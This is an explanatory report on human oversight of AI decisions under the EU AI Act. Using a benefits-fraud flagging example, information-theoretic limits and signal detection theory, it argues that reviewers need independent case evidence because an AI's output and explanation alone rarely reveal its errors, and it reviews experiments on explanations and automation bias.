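# Independent access to case facts as a condition of effective AI oversight

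## What is a reviewer of AI decisions asked to do, and what can the reviewer see?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using a system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for every system it classes as high-risk. In practice, much of this work consists of reviewing decisions one at a time and either letting each stand or overturning it.

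Reviewers of AI decisions vary a lot in what they can see. Some get a score and a few lines explaining it, while others have the whole case file or can call someone to ask about the case. According to one argument about oversight, reviewers who see only a score and its explanation cannot reliably tell the system's mistakes from its correct decisions, and to do so they need the underlying evidence, another source of information, or the true outcome of the case.

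### Who does what under the AI Act

A system can be high-risk in two main ways. It may be embedded in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine, or it may serve a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or access to public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, the National Law Review reported.

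The Act divides the work between two organisations, the provider and the deployer. Under Article 3, in the European Commission's text, the provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Under Article 26, in the same text, the deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. This report uses "reviewers" for the people the Act calls "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned".

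*Article 14*, the central provision, requires in the European Commission's text that providers design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

When a benefits office buys a system to find claimants who have under-reported their income, the software company is the provider, the office is the deployer, and the case handler who receives the flagged claims is the reviewer. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a very similar system that checks benefit applications for irregularities and signs of fraud. When it flags an application, a case handler assesses whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission counts the system as high-risk even though a person makes the assessment, because the flag alone can bring further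 scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as also saying that putting a human in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and positioned to monitor operations consciously and to intervene if necessary. On this definition, someone who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without genuine judgment, is carrying out a step in the procedure, not overseeing it. One person can still hold both roles. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a legal scholar at TU Dresden, reads the Act as allowing oversight persons to be employees who use the system in their own work, or outside third parties. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues include her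 talk in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar. The case handler therefore qualifies as an overseer, provided that she is in a position to notice a wrong flag and do something about it.

### Five layers of information

Suppose a claimant works part-time in a bakery and declares wages of 700 euros for April. The bakery's payroll software sends its April return to the tax authority twice, and the authority's register adds the two together, recording her wages as 1,400 euros. The benefits system compares the register with her declaration and flags her. A case handler might have any of five layers of information about this flag.

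| Layer | What it is | In the bakery case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | What the system delivers about the case | "Income under-reported", a score of 0.92, and a recommendation to reclaim part of April's benefit |
| Explanation | An account, produced by or about the system, of why it gave that output | The gap between registered and declared income raised the score more than anything else |
| Input record | The data about the case that the system actually processed | Declared 700, registered 1,400, plus household size, earlier claims and so on |
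| Independent evidence | Information about the case that comes neither from the system nor from its input record, and does not share their errors | The April payslip, a bank statement, a telephone call to the bakery |
| Ground truth | The correct answer, or the best available measurement of it | She earned 700 euros and declared all of it, so the flag is wrong |

In this case the explanation is accurate, because the gap did drive the score. The input record is also a faithful copy of what the system processed, so a case handler who reads every field will see the same register figure of 1,400 euros that the system found. Her payslip is the first item on the list that could change the case handler's mind.

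Whether a record counts as independent evidence depends on the error being checked. The payslip comes from the same payroll software as the faulty return, but it is still good evidence against a return that the software sent twice, because the duplication happened after the software had calculated the wage. If the software had miscalculated the wage itself, the payslip would contain the same error, and the case handler would need the bank statement. A second government database that draws on the same tax register would not help in either case. Some errors are simpler to check. If the system had read a handwritten 700 as 70, anyone could find the error by comparing the claimant's own form with the input record.

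Ground truth is harder to establish than it appears in the table. The amount the bakery paid in April is a fact, but whether a refund of travel costs counts as income is a question of law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that legal proceedings have no ground truth independent of procedure, and that a judicial decision can be tested only by another legal procedure. The same paper describes a hiring system whose provider supplies minimum selection rates for minority groups as the benchmark for unfairness. A reviewer who measures the system against those rates is using a standard that the provider set for itself. For the benefits office, the best available ground truth is sometimes just the result of a full investigation or an appeal.

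Guidance for organisations often covers only the upper rows of the table. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for companies that use language models in hiring. One item is about what information the overseer gets to counter over-reliance on the system. Its examples are predictions, confidence scores and explanations, which all fall under output or explanation. Another item is about whether overseers can manually correct parsing errors (cases where the software has misread an application), which is hard to do without seeing the application. The checklist therefore seems to rely on some access to source documents, but does not list that access among the things to supply.

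The Commission's examples for benefits offices are more explicit on this point, but they concern which systems count as high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler can fall outside the high-risk class, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The examples do not specify what a reviewer of a high-risk system should be able to see.

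### What makes oversight effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk. From that purpose they derive four conditions, and they hold that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets all of them.

Our case handler needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She has it if she can cancel the flag and the cancellation stops the demand for repayment. If the office sends the demand anyway, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She also needs self-control, meaning that she can decide on any of the courses open to her and follow through. Severe lack of sleep or a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders can take that away. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which here means that she wants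 to mitigate the risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of the people involved. An office that rewards its staff by the amount of money they recover makes this condition harder to meet.

The reviewer also needs epistemic access, which the paper defines as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". She has to know that there is a risk and which action would avert it.

The only obstacle in the bakery case is the case handler's lack of epistemic access. Even if she were well rested, well intentioned and fully authorised to cancel the flag, she would probably still confirm it, because everything on her screen supports it. According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, though they warn against reading this as a theory of legal responsibility. On their account, a reviewer who could not have known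 about the duplicate return is not morally responsible for missing it. An office can therefore assign a named reviewer to every decision and still have nobody who is morally responsible for its mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much a reviewer must know, since different settings call for different levels of access. She may be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. Their examples of useful knowledge are mostly about the system: what it is doing, what state it is in, how to influence it and with what effects. They also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, including explanations, readable inputs and outputs, training, domain expertise and time pressure. The list, which they do not present as exhaustive, does not include a separate source of facts about the case. They do observe that understanding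 a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output, and that the Act's list of what reviewers must be able to do doesn't mention the input.

The definition is therefore a functional test that does not specify which of the five layers supplies the sufficient knowledge. A reviewer has epistemic access if the output and a decent explanation let her avert the risk, but not if she needs the payslip to do so and cannot see it. Which of these is true of a given system is an empirical question. The 2025 seminar adopted the same four conditions, but this is weak corroboration because several of its participants had helped to write them.

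Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues. Their first precondition for it is "information availability", which means that the relevant cues must be accessible, observable and timely. Their examples of cues include confidence estimates, violations of the field's rules, and discrepancies between a system's outputs and valid external benchmarks. However, they do not claim that oversight fails without an external benchmark.

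### Automation bias

Lack of evidence is a different problem from what psychologists call automation bias, though the two are easy to confuse. Sterz and colleagues use a standard definition of the bias, in which people take the output of an automated aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They accept the output when they could have looked for information and weighed it themselves. The bias is most likely with systems that usually work well, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for some time, the habit can become what researchers call learned carelessness.

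This definition of automation bias assumes that the reviewer has other information to seek. A case handler who has the April payslip in the file and does not open it shows automation bias. A colleague who has no payslip and no way of getting one may also confirm flag after flag, but she does so because she has nothing to check the output against. Training, a warning about over-reliance or more time per case might get the first handler to open the payslip, but none of these will give the second a payslip that the office never asked for. The two problems can also occur together, since a reviewer who has learned that checking yields nothing has little reason to keep checking.

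### Two versions of the claim

The claim that reviewers need independent evidence is about detecting errors. Detection requires sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, which is distinct from how readily a reviewer objects. If 20 of 100 flags are wrong, a case handler who cancels every flag catches all 20 errors but also discards 80 correct flags. One who cancels half the flags at random catches about 10 errors and discards about 40 correct flags. Neither has detected errors in this sense, because both cancel wrong and correct flags at the same rate.

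The strong form of the claim, that a reviewer without independent evidence can detect no error at all, seems easy to refute, since one counterexample is enough. If the system flags the bakery worker for under-reporting in a month before her claim began, or puts her April wages at 140,000 euros, a case handler who knows the rules and roughly what bakeries pay will notice. A defender could reply that such background knowledge is itself a kind of independent evidence. That would save the strong form but remove most of its content, because every competent reviewer already has background knowledge, and the claim would no longer imply that anyone has to supply her with anything.

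The weak form is that many important errors stay undetectable without independent evidence, however skilled and diligent the reviewer. The duplicate payroll return is one such error, but a single example cannot establish the weak form, which is a claim about how common these errors are and how much harm they do. The weak form also doesn't imply that evidence is enough. A case handler who has the payslip but no authority to cancel the flag is no better an overseer than before. How far the weak form holds will differ between offices. A careful reader of the input record might catch a good share of the mistakes if the system mostly misapplies the rules to sound data, but will confirm many wrong flags if the wage register itself is full of errors.

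## Why might an output and its explanation fail to reveal an error?

The cause of an error largely determines whether a reviewer can catch it from her screen. The input record may contain a false entry or lack a relevant fact, or the system may draw a faulty inference from a true and complete record.

### Three kinds of error

The bakery worker's duplicated wage is a false entry, and everything on the case handler's screen follows from it. The case handler can detect a false entry from the record alone if two fields conflict, for example if the record lists wages for a month in which it shows no employer. Otherwise, they need independent evidence, such as the April payslip.

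Now suppose the bakery did pay 1,400 euros in April, because the claimant worked extra shifts. She realised her declaration was too low and wrote to the office to correct it, but nobody scanned the letter. Both figures in the record are accurate, but the flag is still wrong because she did report the income. Checking the payslip would mislead the case handler, since it also shows 1,400 euros and would seem to confirm the flag. To find the error, the case handler needs to see the letter or talk to the claimant.

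Independent evidence has to bear on the particular fact that the record lacks, and a reviewer may not know which fact that is. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) points out that people who make decisions with the help of an AI system often have information that the system lacks, but in many settings they don't clearly understand which information it has. An explanation does little to help them, because it can't list a factor that the system never received.

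An inference can be faulty even when every entry in the record is true and nothing is missing. Suppose the register holds 1,400 euros of income, correctly labelled as the total for March and April, and the system compares it with the claimant's declaration for April alone. A case handler who reads the record can see that the periods don't match. A handler who sees only the explanation can see this too, provided that it gives both periods. "The gap between registered and declared income raised the score" would not reveal the error. The explanation must also be faithful to what the system did, since a plausible reconstruction could leave out the faulty step.

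Ground truth would expose any of these errors. If an investigation finds that nothing is owed, the flag was wrong, whatever the cause. But the result of the investigation usually arrives after the decision.

### An upper limit on what the screen can show

There is a general reason why an explanation cannot by itself expose the duplicated wage or the unscanned letter. Write T for the truth about the case, R for the input record, O for the output and E for the explanation. The system computes O from R. Whoever or whatever writes E works from R, O and the inner workings of the system. Nobody goes back to the claimant or the bakery at either step. Two claimants with identical records therefore get the same output and the same explanation, even if one of them hid income and the other did not. (A system that involves some randomness may word the two explanations differently, but the difference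 has nothing to do with who hid income.)

When the truth can affect the output and the explanation only through the record, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(T; O, E) ≤ I(T; R)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. In words, the output and the explanation together carry no more information about the truth than the record does. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) states the general principle that processing observations cannot increase the information content of a signal. For a reviewer who can't see the record, an explanation may still add information to the output by passing on part of the record, such as the two wage figures, but it can't give her more information about the truth than the whole record contains.

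Independent evidence, W, can take her further:

I(T; R, W) = I(T; R) + I(T; W | R)

The last term is the information W adds for someone who already knows the record. It is zero for a second database that only copies the tax register, and positive for the payslip.

Suppose that 1,000 flagged claimants have records that match in every field, with 700 euros declared and 1,400 registered, and that the register is wrong for 100 of them. A case handler who knows this rate would estimate a 10% chance that any one flag is wrong. The explanation is the same for all 1,000, so reading it doesn't change her estimate. A claimant's payslip would move it close to 0% or 100%.

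The inequality also has a version for decisions. It concerns garbling, the statistical term for adding noise to a signal or throwing away detail. According to *Beyond Blackwell* (2026), garbling cannot reduce the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss a decision-maker can achieve with the information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies this to an ideal decision-maker, who knows how every combination of signals relates to the truth and always chooses the best action. It proves that if she already has the features of the case and the model's prediction, an explanation that is a function of the two does not improve her expected performance. If the features include everything the model used, the prediction doesn't improve it either.

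They also estimate how much information an explanation can lose, using hospital data on chest X-rays and a decision about whether to perform a biopsy. On a scale where a correct biopsy scores 1, the ideal decision-maker scores about 0.12 higher with the patient's record than with no information about the individual patient, a gain of roughly 25%. The gain was substantially smaller when the decision-maker had only an explanation, for each of the four types tested.

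The inequality limits what an ideal reasoner could learn, but real reviewers can miss things. If the record has 200 fields, a case handler may overlook the label that gives the wage period, and an explanation that directs her to it lets her use information she already had. Guo and colleagues themselves note that offering people an explanation assumes they don't get everything out of the record unaided. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* describes a similar effect in machine classifiers, which can perform better on processed data than on raw data, although an ideal classifier could not. But if the register figure is false, an explanation that highlights it doesn't help the case handler detect the error.

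The limit also depends on where the explanation comes from. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) suggest including information about the model's errors in its explanations, such as that the model is 90% accurate when a certain word is important to its prediction. Developers can know this only from other cases where they have the right answer, so the explanation contains some ground truth that is not in the record. It would help a case handler to know that one in ten flags of a certain type had proved wrong, even though she wouldn't know which one. The limit also rises if the system consults the claimant's bank statements before it produces its output, because the statements then become part of the input record.

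### Sensitivity and suspicion

The inequality does not show how well an actual reviewer will do. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) use signal detection theory to study this in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They treat the reviewer as a detector of errors in the system's outputs. Errors include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, although someone must first choose a standard for judging unfairness. The theory measures sensitivity separately from response bias, which is how readily people report an error given the same apparent evidence.

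If the reviewer objects to a wrong output, that is a hit. If she objects to a right one, it is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that she objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she objects to. Sensitivity is then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

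The formula comes from a simple model. Every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspect it is. Wrong outputs look more suspect on average, and the impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d'. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the model to people who use automated aids, explains that a detector with a d' of zero cannot distinguish the two groups. Response bias is the point on the scale of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to object. A common measure of it is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which falls as she objects more readily.

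In this example with invented figures, 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. One reviewer sees the output and an explanation, and objects when the explanation looks implausible, which happens for 20% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. She makes 20 + 90 = 110 objections, of which 18% are justified, and her d' is −0.84 − (−1.28) = 0.44.

Another reviewer has payslips and objects when the payslip contradicts the output. Payslips contradict 85% of the wrong outputs. They also contradict 3% of the right ones, because a payslip may be for the wrong month or the claimant may have a second job. She makes 85 + 27 = 112 objections, of which 76% are justified, and her d' is 1.04 − (−1.88) = 2.92. The two reviewers object almost equally often, so a manager who only counted objections would see little difference between them.

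Suppose the manager tells the reviewer who sees explanations to be more suspicious. She lowers her threshold for flagging an output, but wrong and right outputs look as similar to her as before. If d' stays at 0.44, her hit rate determines her false-alarm rate.

| Reviewer | Objections to the 100 wrong outputs | Objections to the 900 right outputs | Share of objections justified | d' | Correct final decisions if every objection reverses the output |
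| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation, usual threshold | 20 | 90 | 18% | 0.44 | 830 |
| Explanation, more suspicious | 50 | 297 | 14% | 0.44 | 653 |
| Explanation, very suspicious | 85 | 652 | 12% | 0.44 | 333 |
| Payslip | 85 | 27 | 76% | 2.92 | 958 |

She would have to object to 737 of the 1,000 decisions to catch as many errors as the payslips expose. Across the three explanation rows, c falls from 1.06 to 0.22 and then to −0.82, while d' stays the same. Training that only urges staff to be more sceptical would also lower c without changing d'.

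The last column shows that a reviewer who approved everything would leave 900 correct decisions, more than she does at any of the three thresholds. Accuracy is not a good guide to oversight either, since that reviewer would be 90% accurate and catch no errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies of AI-assisted decisions often report accuracy and agreement with the AI but not whether the system's design has shifted people's threshold for evidence.

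A d' of 0.44 still has some use. If the office responds to an objection by requesting the payslip instead of immediately reversing the output, it needs to request only 110 payslips, which will cover 20 of the 100 wrong outputs. The other 80 go through unchecked. More suspicion may also be sensible if a missed error does far more harm than a needless objection. The best level of suspicion also depends on how accurate the system is. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate.

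Explanations can change how readily a reviewer rejects an output. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that came with accounts of how an AI assistant had reached them. The models could always see the evidence against the wrong recommendations, and they rejected almost all of these, however detailed the account was. But as the accounts became more elaborate, one model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two of the five models barely changed.

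The payslip figures assume that the reviewer looks at the payslip and trusts it over the system, which reviewers may not do. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which physicians who could replay the heart sounds still missed many of the AI's errors.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

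The 20% hit rate is made up, but there is an argument that low rates should be common. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets her verify that the AI's recommendation is correct. They propose this to explain why experiments on explanations have had mixed results. They count it as success only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

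Fok and Weld use a maze as an example of a task that allows verification. Asked whether any valid path leads from the entrance to the exit, the AI answers yes and highlights one. A person can then check the answer by tracing that path to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of solving the maze herself. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. The check can confirm a yes but can't refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no valid path exists. If the maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest, a path to that exit isn't enough to verify the claim, but the shortest paths to all three would be.

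When an AI judges whether a film review is positive, the usual explanations don't let a person verify its answer. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI wrongly classifies a review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. Those phrases do appear in the review and are positive, but the reviewer also complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. Someone who looks only at the highlighted phrases will agree with the AI, and she has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

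Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations of this type so rarely help. An AI can make a bad decision for a credible reason, as with the film review, or reach a correct answer for a bad reason. In signal detection terms, the first lowers the hit rate and the second raises the false-alarm rate, so both reduce d'.

A person who checks a path against the drawing of the maze has checked the answer, because the drawing contains the whole truth about the maze. But the claimant's record doesn't contain the whole truth about her income, so a case handler can verify against it that the system read 700 and 1,400 correctly and subtracted one from the other, and the flag will still be wrong. Fok and Weld give an example of highlighted text that does work, a sentence stating Albert Einstein's birthplace, on the condition that the source is trustworthy. An explanation that can be checked against the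 record can therefore expose faulty inferences, but the case handler needs information from outside the record to find false entries and missing facts.

Guo and colleagues reject the thesis. They argue that an explanation that doesn't directly reveal the right answer can still be useful if it helps a person make better use of her private knowledge, for example by indicating that the model is unreliable. This does seem to show that "only" is too strong, but the person in their example has private knowledge to use. If a case handler has only the output and the explanation, a warning that the model is unreliable gives her a reason to doubt the flag but no way to tell whether it is wrong.

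A prediction can also turn out wrong even when the record was true and complete and the inference was sound. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld treat this uncertainty as a limit on what verification can achieve. More evidence about the defendant may improve the estimate, but it can't establish on the day of the decision what he will do.

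### What the reviewer already knows

A reviewer who had no independent evidence and knew nothing about the task would be unable to detect any error. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for a person who sees the case, the model's prediction, and an explanation that comes only from the model. If the prediction is the best the model can make from its input, the explanation cannot improve the person's understanding of the right answer, or of whether the model has made an error, unless she brings some knowledge of the task herself.

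In their example, an alien who understands no human language has to sort texts by topic. The explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model connects this word with the sports category, but because the word is only a string of bits to the alien, it gives no clue about whether the text is about sport.

Chen, Feng and colleagues describe two ways in which people can combine an explanation with what they already know to detect an error. First, they can judge whether the model used relevant information. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung-cancer model that justifies its diagnosis by highlighting an artefact outside the lung. Second, people can judge whether the model used the information in a sensible way. For example, someone who believes that education lowers the risk of reoffending will distrust a model that counts it as raising the risk. The case handler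 makes this second kind of judgment when he or she notices that the system has compared two months' wages with one month's declaration.

These judgments can be wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as important. The word was a useful signal in that data because paid writers had produced fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood. Most people would call the word irrelevant and distrust the prediction, but a reviewer who objected whenever she saw it highlighted would have raised false alarms.

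A reviewer may also know something about the particular case. If the explanation cites 1,400 euros in April wages and the case handler phoned the bakery about this claimant last week, she will see at once that the figure is false. The explanation helped by showing her the false entry, but she recognized the error because of the phone call. Guo and colleagues propose a test for such private knowledge. It takes the decisions that people make without the explanation and checks whether an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's data would do better if she also knew those decisions. If she would, the people have information that is missing from the model's data.

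So the strong form is false, and how much an explanation helps depends on which errors the system makes. Suppose 70 of the 100 wrong outputs in the earlier example came from faulty inferences that the explanations made obvious, the explanations exposed none of the other 30, and false alarms stayed at 10%. The reviewer would then object 160 times, 44% of her objections would be justified, and her d' would be about 1.8. If 95 of the wrong outputs came from errors in the wage register instead, even a perfect explanation of the system's reasoning would directly expose at most five.

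In the bakery case, an experienced case handler might notice that 1,400 is exactly twice 700, a clue the system missed. If she has seen duplicated payroll returns before, she may suspect another one, especially if the explanation prints the two figures side by side. But a claimant who worked double her usual hours in April and declared her usual wage would produce the same two figures. To find out which happened, the case handler has to see the payslip or ring the bakery.

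## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors in experiments?

In a typical experiment, people do a task that an AI system has already attempted. One group sees only the AI's answers, another sees the same answers with explanations, and the researchers make sure that some of the answers are wrong. For oversight, the most important result is how people do on the cases the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this result, because an explanation that makes people more likely to accept any answer will help them when the AI is right and hurt them when it is wrong, and the two effects may cancel out.

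### Explanations and agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues found roughly this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Earlier studies had credited explanations with improving people's decisions, but their AI systems were much more accurate than the people. Anything that makes people agree with such a system will make their decisions more accurate, and letting the system decide alone would improve accuracy further. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate.

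Online workers, about 100 per condition, each classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in US law school admissions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

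On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer were 88% accurate. On the other two tasks, adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy either. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in response bias, since people objected less often whether the answer was right or wrong.

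For the book reviews, however, the same type of explanation raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5% compared with showing confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could classify those particular reviews correctly without help. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and started to rely on it less. If so, the improvement came largely from their own knowledge and from the feedback, a form of ground truth that a case handler rarely gets so quickly.

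The researchers also tried explanations that argued for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI's answer must still work out the right one. Explanations written by a human expert didn't improve accuracy significantly either, though on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Asking reviewers whether explanations are helpful is therefore a poor test of whether they catch more errors.

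### Clinicians and wrong advice

Professionals might do better, because they have the background knowledge to recognise a bad reason. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician worked through five scenarios without advice and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. A third of the recommendations were wrong.

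Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. The table gives their averages with advice.

| What came with the recommendation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A placebo, saying only that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
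| Four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient, compiled by experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered scores overall, to 0.299. Of its four versions, only the one that listed features of the patient's history led to significantly lower scores than no advice (0.262 against 0.357, a small difference of 0.28 standard deviations). This doesn't establish that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful, because the average score with the same advice unexplained was 0.298, and the margins of error for 0.262 and 0.298 overlap widely. Scores under wrong advice were highest when the explanation gave prescribing rules, as one might expect, since a clinician can compare those with the patient's history, but that difference is also too small to rely on.

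The clinicians had the information they needed to reject at least some of the bad advice. In one scenario, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which is less suitable for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, and the patient description included that history. General wariness of AI didn't help either. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed the recommendation 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, but accuracy was slightly lower among clinicians with greater familiarity.

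Wrong advice had a much larger effect in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which tested outputs without explanations. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from BI-RADS, the standard grading system for mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers.

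The higher figures come from readings with good suggestions rather than unaided readings, so these drops overstate the harm from bad suggestions if the good ones helped. The system was also simulated, and it would be unusual for a real product to make ten correct suggestions in a row and then have a 30% error rate. Still, every radiologist had the mammogram on the screen, and most went along with grades that it contradicted. This is much closer to automation bias than to a lack of evidence, and it is a problem for the view that access to the record is enough. Nobody in the experiment saw an explanation, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped.

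### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

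Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Compared with the better of the two working alone, the difference was −0.25 in the 142 results where people saw an explanation and −0.21 in the 228 where they didn't. This is good evidence against the idea that explanations generally improve decisions. It is weaker evidence about error detection, because most of these results measure overall performance, where gains when the AI is right can offset losses when it is wrong. The analysis also records only whether an explanation was present, so it groups a list of influential words with a solution that a person can check. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features of the experiments, but they had too few studies to test this.

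The result did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. With photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That fits the proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues that an explanation can't help a person who brings no knowledge of the task.

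Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a reviewer who makes the human-AI combination slightly less accurate overall may still be worth having if she prevents rare and very damaging errors.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), still finds a shortfall. It uses AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and update the calculation, and estimates the gap at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the gap may not have grown. If it has, part of the reason could be that AI systems have become harder to beat.

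### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that these explanations make the answers more convincing without making mistakes easier to spot.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers that came with an explanation, with sources, with both or with neither. Sources are closer to evidence than to explanations because readers can check the answer against them, so the answers without sources give the cleanest test of explanations. Among these, an explanation made people more likely to agree with a right answer (78.2% did). Its effect on accuracy was significantly less favourable when the answer was wrong (interaction −1.00, standard error 0.28). People also found explained answers more satisfying and more reliable, whether or not the answers were correct.

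In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. With explanations, they relied on it more, and much of the increase came from wrong predictions. This suggests that explanations reduced that ability, which is worse than a shift in response bias, although the analysis was exploratory and overall accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably without noticeably improving their decisions, so people evidently don't always spend that extra time checking the answer.

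*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on explanations that were chains of reasoning with deliberately planted flaws. People's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who agreed more found fewer flaws. This is a correlation, so people may have agreed because they missed the flaws. Missing steps were hard to detect, possibly because readers filled them in themselves. A case handler could easily do the same with an explanation that skips from two wage figures to a finding of fraud.

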